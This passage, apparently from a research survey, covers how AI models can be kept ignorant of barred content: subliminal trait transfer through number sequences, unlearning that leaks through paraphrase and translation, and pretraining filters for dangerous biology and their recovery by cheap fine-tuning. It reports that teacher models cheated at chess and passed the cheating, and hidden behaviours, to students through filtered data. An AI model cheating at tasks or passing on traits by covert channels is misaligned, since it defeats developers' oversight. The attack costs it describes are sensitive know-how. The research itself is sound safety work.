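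The numbers must carry some information about the teacher's instruction, since on average they are more likely with it than without it. If each sequence were only 0.1% more likely with the instruction, 25,800 of them together would multiply the odds that the teacher had received it by 1.001²⁵⁸⁰⁰, or about 160 billion. Someone who suspected the exact instruction and had a copy of the model could do this calculation, but a filter that searched the sequences for references to cats would find none, because they contain only numbers.

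Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

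A simplified version shows why. Let δ be the change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be a matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs for some prompt. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

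δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|².

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher and student respond differently to the prompt. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore also moves the student some way towards the teacher's other habits, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular habit will appear.

The argument does not hold if the student started from different weights, because δ has no particular meaning relative to those weights. This fits what Cloud and colleagues found. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report that the love of owls passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A shared base model may not be strictly necessary, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

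Dubiński and colleagues also found that students can pick up a skill as well as a favourite animal. They trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, after the researchers had removed anything about spelling or counting letters. A student trained on these answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, while another trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%. When the researchers restricted the training of both teacher and student to one part of the network, the student reached 59.8%.

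Their other experiments involved behaviour that would worry a developer more. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names from the teacher's training, and to none with men's names. Another teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. These contain more information than the text alone, which was all the letter-counting students had.

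It's less clear how easily this happens in ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was weak if LoRA restricted training too much or too little, and that it disappeared when all the weights could change. Feng and colleagues traced the first result to using one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every setting. When they tuned the learning rate for each setting, the most restricted students acquired the preference most strongly. Together with their results on 500,000 sequences, this is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on LoRA.

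Nief and colleagues' other main finding is harder to dismiss. Students trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction named the wolf in up to 50.4% of answers when tested with that instruction, but in at most 13.1% when tested without it. The original model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. Feng and colleagues used the standard instruction in both training and testing, so their results don't show whether a preference would persist if the instruction changed.

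A related effect, phantom transfer, complicates the case for barring sources. Teacher models with a particular trait write ordinary prose, and a language model told what the trait is removes every answer that seems to hint at it. Feng and colleagues recount that the trait can still pass to a student with a different base model, so refusing data from models closely related to the student isn't enough. But later work found subtle traces of the trait in these texts, which people and language models could often identify. Better inspection might therefore catch some of this data, though it can't catch a preference hidden in numbers.

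A developer could also inspect the student instead of its data. Egan and colleagues fine-tune several copies of the original model, each on the teacher's outputs for a different task. They look for a change in the weights that is nearly the same in every copy, because the trait should affect all the copies in the same way while the skills they learn differ. Exaggerating that change makes the model start mentioning the trait. In their tests, removing it suppressed the animal preferences with almost no effect on task performance. The method always finds some shared change, though, so someone still has to determine whether it is a trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone, including some traits that didn't show up when the students helped to generate images.

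Refusing the teacher's data doesn't require this investigation. A student that never trains on anything the teacher influenced can't acquire its traits this way, whether or not anybody knows what they are. But the developer has to know which model wrote each text, and the rule has to cover copies and other indirect influence. Developers also train models on the outputs of other models to pass on useful abilities, and a ban on the source keeps those out too. The student trained on the original model's answers picked up no hidden trait from the letter-counting teacher, but it didn't get any better at counting letters either.

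## The same content in other words, languages and formats

A list of numbers can pass on a love of cats to an AI without any reader noticing. More often, a barred fact appears openly but in different words. A designer who bars the belief that there is a server in the basement presumably also wants to bar the belief that the basement contains a server, and the German sentence "Im Keller steht ein Server". To write a general rule, the designer has to decide when two sentences have the same content.

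### When two sentences make the same claim

If propositions are sets of possibilities, all three basement sentences express the same one, so an ideal agent has a single credence for all of them. A limit on that credence also limits the agent's credence in stronger claims. Every possibility with a red server in the basement has a server there, so if the agent's credence in a server can't exceed 0.3, its credence in a red one can't either. The limit doesn't extend to weaker claims, so the agent could still be 90% confident that the basement contains either a server or a freezer.

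This account fails for arithmetic. "333 is not prime" and "2 + 2 = 4" are both true in every possibility, so they count as the same proposition, and a mathematician barred from believing the first would be barred from believing any truth of arithmetic. Barring a sentence instead is far too narrow, because changing one word gets around the bar.

Some philosophers prefer a notion in between, on which a proposition is made up of the things and properties it is about. "333 is not prime" is then a different proposition from "2 + 2 = 4", because only the first is about 333. But this notion may treat too many propositions as different. "Ann sold Bob the server" and "Bob bought the server from Ann" seem to involve different relations, so they would count as different propositions, yet anyone who wanted to keep the sale secret would bar both.

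Translation can also make it hard to say what someone believes. In an example by the philosopher Saul Kripke, a Frenchman called Pierre believes "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there and sincerely says that London is not pretty, without realizing that London is the city he calls Londres. It is hard to say whether Pierre believes that London is pretty, and equally hard to say what a language model knows if it states a fact in one language and denies it in another.

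Researchers who test unlearning use working definitions of "the same content". Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, count two answers as the same if each follows from the other, and use a separate language model to judge this. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, decide what counts as a correct answer before they translate a question. For example, a translator must not turn "which city" into "where", because the name of a country would then be correct. The first definition has, in principle, the same flaw as sets of possibilities, since any two truths of arithmetic follow from each other, but it works well enough for facts such as where an author was born.

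### Suppressing a sentence and getting its paraphrase

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. If training lowers the probability of one token, others have to gain what it loses. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, a 2026 paper on unlearning, calculates how much a synonym gains. Let pₜ be the probability of the target token and pₛ that of the synonym. If training pushes the target's probability to nearly zero and leaves the ratios between all the other tokens unchanged, the synonym's new probability is

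pₛ′ = pₛ/(1 − pₜ).

Suppose a model completes "In the basement there is a" with "server" 90% of the time, "computer" 8% of the time and something else 2% of the time. Once training has suppressed "server", the probability of "computer" rises to 80% (0.08/0.10). The model no longer produces the barred word, but its output still reveals most of the fact.

Real training doesn't keep the ratios fixed. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a Llama 2 model with several likely candidates for the next token. Suppressing the first candidate made the second the most likely, and further suppression spread the probability over random tokens. In a Gemma model with only one likely candidate, suppressing it spread the probability over random tokens right away.

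Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found a similar shift in whole answers, which they call the squeezing effect. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 imaginary authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. One question is what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in, and the original answer is that she writes in English to reach a global audience. Negative preference optimization cut the probability of that answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English."

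A model not trained on this author might also answer English, so the example proves little by itself. Li and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing with a model retrained without the forgotten authors. They sorted the original model's possible answers by likelihood and used another language model to rate how close each was in meaning to the answer they wanted to remove. The most likely fifth were the closest. Answers given after negative preference optimization were nearly as close, and considerably closer than the retrained model's.

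Gradient ascent also raised the probability of paraphrases at first. It then damaged the model so badly that the model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". The standard scores were all zero, which would normally indicate perfect forgetting.

To fix this, Li and colleagues suppress whatever the model would say instead. One version lowers the probability of the model's other likely tokens along with the target's. A second, more thorough version has the model write several confident answers to each question and adds them to the forget set. The table shows the second version's results with Llama 3.1 8B on a score that combines forgetting with how useful the model remains.

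| Share of authors to forget | Negative preference optimization | With the model's own answers added | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The remedy helped most at 5%, and at 1% it left most of the gap. In another test, it cut a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 58% to 54%, whereas it fell to 44% with negative preference optimization.

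*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* questions whether the paraphrases are a failure, since nobody has settled whether the method is meant for untraining or unlearning. But even untraining should produce a model that behaves like the retrained one. After negative preference optimization, the model's answers were closer to the original than the retrained model's were, so on this evidence the method achieved neither untraining nor unlearning.

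### Reworded questions and other formats

Users can also change their wording, and tests disagree on whether this recovers removed facts. Shao and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about events after its release, such as Hurricane Helene, and tried six methods of removing them. They then asked about each fact in the original wording and in three others. For the forgotten facts, scores on the new wordings ranged from 3.7 percentage points below the original to 1.6 points above it, so rewording recovered almost nothing.

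*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning, but far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims. Forgetting also looked stronger on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025), which tested knowledge of 200 famous people, also found that forgetting depended on the format of the training examples.

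One possible explanation is that Shao and colleagues' model had learned each fact from a single question and answer in each language, so its knowledge may have depended on the wording from the start. Even on facts it was supposed to keep, rewording the question lowered the score by as much as 20.7 points. A model's knowledge of a famous person comes from many texts of different kinds, and suppressing that knowledge in one form may leave it intact in others. If so, the two less encouraging results are the better guide to knowledge from ordinary training.

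A method can avoid depending on wording by checking what a question means. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a gate that compares each question with the forbidden material and changes the model's internal activity if the two are close in meaning. In a test on a small Llama model, original and paraphrased questions gave identical results. The gate relies on a program trained to place paraphrases near each other, so it has to recognize the forbidden subject, just as the filter against pictures of Spiderman does.

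### Forgetting in one language

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) used a version of TOFU in five languages, with Hindi and Chinese also written in the Latin alphabet. Lizzo and Heck removed facts from Llama 3 in English, then applied TOFU's test, which a model passes if a statistical comparison finds no clear difference between it and a model trained without the facts. The unlearned model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Poor translation is unlikely to be the reason, because bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of the sampled Hindi translations.

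Xiang and colleagues studied how the language in which a model learned a fact affects what it forgets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU in one language at a time, then trained it, in the same or another language, to say that it didn't know the answers to questions about certain authors. The table shows how closely its answers about those authors matched the correct ones, out of 100, when they asked in the language of the original fine-tuning.

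| Language of learning and asking | Before unlearning | After unlearning in that language | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 | 86 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 | 87 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 | 89 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 | 5 |

Forgetting tended to spread further between languages that share a script or a family. The Turkish result is odd because the model trained in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the model connects the English question with the right fact but can't put the answer into English. In support, they found that a model trained in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when they told it to answer in English.

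They also found that unlearning mainly changed the later layers of the network, where the model turns what it has retrieved into words. Reversing one general shift in the model's internal activity restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in a Gemma model. These figures are best cases, because the researchers tuned the strength of the reversal on the forgotten questions. Still, the results suggest that unlearning had suppressed the facts without erasing them.

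Shao and colleagues saw forgetting spread much further, perhaps because they had taught their model every fact in all ten languages. They scored each answer by how many words it shared, in order, with the correct one. The average score was 0.77 before unlearning. Unlearning in one language with negative preference optimization reduced it to 0.08 in that language and 0.11 in the other nine. Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because the score was higher in the other nine languages, but a model trained without the facts scored 0.21, so on average the method reduced scores too far.

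The results behind this average also differ widely between languages. One method combines gradient ascent with further training on facts the model should keep. Unlearning in Bengali with this method left a score of 0.519 in English, while unlearning in English left only 0.009 in Bengali. Negative preference optimization preserved harmless related facts almost perfectly in the language of unlearning, but cut the score on them from 0.76 to 0.39 in the other languages.

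Shao and colleagues also tried to make the model forget a fact in one language and keep it in the others, but none of the six methods could do this. Current unlearning methods thus seem to bar more than a single sentence but less than the claim it expresses.

### Pictures with tiny changes

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had undergone approximate untraining with models retrained without the forgotten pictures. The two kinds of model may agree on a forgotten picture but disagree after a change too small for a person to notice. The paper calls it residual knowledge when the first kind still recognizes altered versions that the retrained kind gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this affected more than 7% of the forgotten pictures.

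They also prove that some disagreement is unavoidable when inputs have many dimensions, as pictures do. Suppose untraining matches retraining to within the allowances ε and δ. As the number of dimensions grows, the lower bound on the probability that the two models disagree about a picture, or about one very close to it, approaches

2δ/(1 − e^−ε).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.21. The proof assumes that the models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. That is a strong assumption about two models meant to be alike, but most possible inputs are meaningless noise, and nobody trains models to agree on those.

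Hsu and colleagues use a remedy similar to that of Li and colleagues. They search for altered pictures that the model still recognizes and train it not to recognize them. Their experiments cover only images, so the 7% figure doesn't show how often a small change to a question would bring back a fact in a language model.

### One fact in four forms

If the designer bars a building inspector's report as a source, its wording, language and format make no difference, because the agent never reads it. But if somebody publishes a translation or a summary elsewhere, the designer has to say whether the bar covers everything derived from the report, as with copies of the camera's footage.

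Suppose the barred report contains the sentence "There is a server in the basement". The table compares what happens when an ideal agent encounters the fact in that form and in three others.

| Form | Only the report is barred | The report and everything derived from it are barred | The belief is barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original sentence in the report | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| A forum post saying "They keep a server in the cellar" | gets through | blocked if the writer relied on the report | blocked |
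| A German article saying "Im Keller steht ein Server" | gets through | blocked if it is based on the report | blocked |
| A worked argument from the high electricity bill | gets through | gets through, unless a premise came from the report | blocked, but the agent must doubt a premise |

The content restriction blocks all four, but only because an ideal agent recognizes the same claim in any form. Unlearning in language models is much less thorough. A model may stop giving the original sentence but still give a paraphrase, and whether it forgets a translation depends on the languages involved. It can also often reconstruct a fact from others it still knows. Shao and colleagues didn't retrain a model to serve as the standard for forgetting in only one language, because the training examples left in the other nine languages might have taught it the fact again.

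### Putting the fact back in the prompt

A user can also put the missing facts in the prompt, and the model may then behave as though it had never lost them. Shumailov and colleagues called this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning* (2024). Even a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted documents has this weakness. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to control content will also need filters.

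In the basement example, an agent that isn't allowed to use the camera can still believe its owner if she says there is a server, but an agent whose credence is fixed at 0.2 can't, so it would be a poor assistant if she wanted help repairing the server.

Existing methods sometimes have this effect by accident. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that unlearned models often failed to use a removed fact even when the prompt contained the correct answer. The paper treats this as a defect and modifies several methods so that the model can still use facts given in the prompt, while forgetting about as much as before.

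A model may still be able to use a removed fact when a user supplies it, and whether that is a defect depends on why the developer removed the fact. A patient who has had her records erased may still want her doctor to paste her file into the prompt and get a summary. A developer who has removed a hazardous subject would probably prefer that the model couldn't work with it at all. A user who types in a complete fact already has it, so the greater danger comes from someone who supplies part of what is needed and relies on the model's general abilities for the rest. Removing more facts won't prevent that, because the user can supply those too, but a filter might if it could recognize the subject in any wording and any language.

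## Training a model to be ignorant

To train a model under a source restriction, a developer needs a label on each input that shows whether the model may learn from it. Under a content restriction, the developer has to measure the model's beliefs during training and correct any that leave their permitted range.

Let D be the training data, F the barred documents, and L(x; θ) the loss on a text x, which measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts that text. Training under a source restriction looks for the weights that minimize

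Σ L(x; θ), summed over all x in D∖F.

Training under a content restriction looks for the weights that minimize

Σ L(x; θ) + λ · P(θ), summed over all x in D,

where P measures how far the barred belief lies outside its range and λ sets how much that counts. The barred documents are missing from the first formula, so nothing rewards the model for predicting them. In the second formula they are still present. The first term rewards the model for whatever it learns from them, and the second penalizes it for showing the result.

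The developer can only compute P from something observable, usually the model's answers to a set of questions. A model may lower P by changing those answers without losing the belief, much as unlearned models stopped stating a fact in one wording but stated it in another.

Labels have a different weakness, because any barred document the developer fails to label goes into training. Siddiqui and colleagues note that methods with a training signal can often remove a capability even when the developer has found only some of the examples behind it, provided those examples are relevant.

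### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could keep a language model from learning about biological weapons. They were mainly interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects close to bioweapons, with questions that are harmless in themselves.

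O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages. First, a language model extracted technical terms from scientific papers on the dangerous subjects to make a blocklist. About 92% of the documents in the main training data contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, which estimated how likely each document was to contain dangerous knowledge. The classifier was trained partly on papers that another model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, so that it would recognize the subjects in other formats. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors and used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

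The table compares an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. One filter discarded every document that the blocklist flagged, and the other used the classifier to decide which to discard.

| Filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, each answer scored separately | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
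| Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the filtered models showed essentially no knowledge when they judged each answer separately. They did better when they could compare the options, perhaps because the options contain clues to the right answer. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but that may not have removed every clue.

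Filtering hardly affected general ability on these tests, although the blocklist alone removed over 8% of the documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier catches 98% of the dangerous documents, its precision is 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models on papers about the dangerous subjects. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The best of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous texts. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models' ignorance.

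This resistance is greater than other methods provide, but it is cheap to overcome. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues think the documents may be the main obstacle, since the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make. If so, how well filtering protects a secret in a public model depends largely on how hard it is for attackers to get documents that contain it.

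Supplying the information in the prompt defeats filtering. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract of the relevant paper. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A company that keeps its model's weights private could take advantage of a filtered model's ability to use information in the prompt, by giving only trusted researchers access to a database of dangerous biology.

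O'Brien and colleagues also tried to control the model's beliefs more directly by teaching it false ones. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers, either with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice or with radical changes that repeatedly brought in school biology. Adding these texts to the training data gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning filtered models on them often raised their scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the test. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately didn't give the model a coherent set of false beliefs.

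Filtering seems to work better for facts than for habits. Other researchers had found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents, but can become rude or compliant without any particular knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly judges that filtering works better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

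### Filtering single tokens

If an otherwise harmless document contains one dangerous sentence, a document filter has to delete the whole document or let the sentence through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short phrases quoted in English web pages. They therefore filter individual tokens.

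The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and they wanted their models to keep their knowledge of biology. Whether a token such as "virus" is medical depends on the words around it, so they needed labels that reflected context. To get these, they identified 600 features in the internal activity of an existing language model that respond to medical content, and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the training data.

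The researchers tried two ways of barring a medical token. With loss masking, the model reads the token as context but doesn't train on predicting it. With removal, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees it. Removal is the stricter source restriction, because with loss masking the model can still learn how the barred token relates to the permitted ones.

The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. If model size and training data grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters. With token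 removal, the equivalent unfiltered model had about 22 million.

On two medical exams, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. One answered a question about bone cysts by describing them as a type of bacteria. In subjects far from medicine, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, though token filtering made them slightly worse at biology. With both kinds of filtering, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew as the models got larger.

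A model trained without material on a subject can still learn to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model did better because it only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. It had more difficulty telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to set different rules for two barred subjects.

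Filtering depends on accurate labels. In experiments that flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, and this worked better for larger models because they could learn the permitted subjects from what remained. But the labels record whether a token is about medicine, which is an imperfect guide to whether it teaches a model medicine. For example, training on lists of numbers can pass on a love of cats, even though the lists don't mention cats.

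### Parameters built to be deleted

Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking, a method that can work with less complete labels. The developer leaves dangerous text in the training data, reserves a small part of the network for it, and deletes that part after training.

In ordinary training, the gradient specifies how each parameter should change to improve the prediction of an example. Shilov and colleagues set some of these changes to zero, depending on the example's label:

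| Label on the example | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Barred subject | all | only the reserved ones |
| Permitted subject | all but the reserved ones | all but the reserved ones |
| None | all | all |

The permitted examples train the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

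Unlabelled examples can change any parameter, but their dangerous content can still end up in the reserved part, probably because the labelled examples have already put knowledge of the barred subject there. When an unlabelled example covers that subject, the reserved parameters contribute much of the model's prediction, so they also receive much of the correction. Researchers call this absorption.

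Shilov and colleagues tested it with a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the barred subject. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to each other) and 64 of the 2,048 other hidden units for Spanish. They examined the gradients and found that Spanish text did mostly change the reserved parameters, even without masking.

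To measure leakage, they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. Larger models leaked less, though the largest in this comparison was still tiny by current standards.

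Spanish is an easy subject to isolate because it shares few words with English. The researchers also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared gradient masking with a filter that removed only articles classed as biology, and with a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For any given level of general knowledge, gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. The model also kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than it did with the strict filter. However, it learned more slowly, as if about 5% of the training compute had been wasted.

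The researchers wouldn't expect their method to beat filtering if the labels were perfect. Its advantage is that it generalizes from the examples the developer has labelled to others on the same subject, as unlearning is also supposed to do. The model learns the barred material, but in a place where the developer can delete it.

The developer also gets two models from one training run, an ignorant one and a knowledgeable one that could serve trusted users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extend this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) with a separate module for each barred subject. They trained a model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for private code. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as training a new model on filtered data. One training run covered five combinations of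 subjects, which would have taken five runs with filtering. When the researchers labelled only part of the data, their method removed the subjects far better than filtering. The results continued to track those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

### How fast the knowledge comes back

All these methods change the model during its initial training. Post-hoc unlearning, which changes a finished model, takes much less compute. Several research groups have compared the two approaches by measuring how much fine-tuning on the barred subject a model needs to match an unfiltered one.

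Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is a post-hoc unlearning method. It pushes the model's internal activity on barred text towards a random pattern and is designed to leave its activity on other text unchanged. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the RMU model recovered its biology knowledge after training on 13 million tokens of biology text. The model trained on narrowly filtered data needed 85 million tokens, and the models trained with the strict filter and with gradient masking each needed 92 million.

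Rathi and Radford found a smaller gap between RMU and document filtering, but a large one between RMU and token removal. Before fine-tuning, their RMU model was substantially worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so it looked the most ignorant. Its loss then fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. Some of the knowledge had apparently survived, and a little training restored access to it, whereas a model that has never seen the barred text has to learn that knowledge for the first time.

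*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi first removed the most medical fifth of the training data, measured in tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the rest, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The filter restricts the inputs to ordinary training, while the extra steps train the model not to know medical content.

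With 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 100,000 tokens from PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. With suppression added, it needed 2.09 million, 20 times as many. This ratio grew with model size, from 3 at 113 million parameters to 4 at 224 million and 14 at 521 million. Adding suppression made general text only slightly harder for the model to predict, though the model lost somewhat more knowledge of biology than with filtering alone.

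The next table shows the three comparisons on one scale. Each figure is the amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery, divided by the amount needed after document filtering in the same study.

| Method | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | Rathi and Radford: medicine, 1.8 billion | Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RMU | 0.15 | 0.7 | 1.5 (after filtering) |
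| Token loss masking | – | 2 | – |
| Token removal | – | 9 | 2.2 |
| Gradient masking | 1.1 | – | – |
| Filtering with suppression | – | – | 20 |

RMU scores above 1 in the last column because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered, so the score means that unlearning added a little to filtering, not that it beat filtering. Token removal worked much better in one medical study than in the other, so these ratios evidently depend on the size of the model and the details of the filter.

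The absolute amounts differ even more. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model recovered after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million. One reason may be that they measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted PubMed papers, and a model trained on web pages can get better at that just by learning how such papers are written, before it learns much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on medical questions, where the suppressed model stayed behind the filtered one throughout the fine-tuning. Suppression therefore made recovery take longer, but even the suppressed model's 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning amount to only 0.01% of what it had trained on.

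Glarou and Jaggi also tried other training signals in place of gradient ascent. Some trained the model towards giving every token an equal probability on medical text, which comes closer to fixing a credence at an uninformed value. Others trained it to imitate a weaker model. Gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general ability. They suggest this may be because gradient ascent only discourages the right prediction and leaves ordinary training to shape the rest, whereas the other signals also train the model towards particular predictions.

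Training programs keep running averages of past gradients to decide the size and direction of the next step. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the model at first looked far more ignorant of medicine, but nearly all of the extra ignorance vanished within a few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing also severely damaged the model's knowledge of biology. Keeping separate averages avoided most of this damage.

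Suppression makes some labelling errors more harmful. If the classifier wrongly marks a useful biology paper as medical, a filter only deprives the model of that paper. With suppression, the developer may also train the model to get the paper's contents wrong.

### What developers say they filter

Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues looked at what several developers had said about their filtering by 2025 and found that none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, how they had removed it, or how they had judged the result.

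The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent example. Beam's developer removed duplicate and near-duplicate text to limit memorization, filtered out material that was not safe for work, and scrubbed sensitive personal information. It plans to apply detection "for individual harms" to future training data. Removing duplicates and personal details helps protect privacy, but it doesn't test whether a model can stay ignorant of a dangerous subject.

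Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. To test how well such a safeguard lasts, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Their widest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, because a model might learn about viruses from those.

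Filtering made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Nearly all the damage the researchers could establish was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, the largest filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one, so an average over all viruses would have overstated the protection against influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 in computing time for the largest model.

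### When the agent chooses what to learn

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the model would read. An agent that can search the web, run tests or ask questions has some control over its evidence, and its designers usually reward it for getting things right. No experiment discussed here tests what happens under those conditions, so the claims that follow rest on argument.

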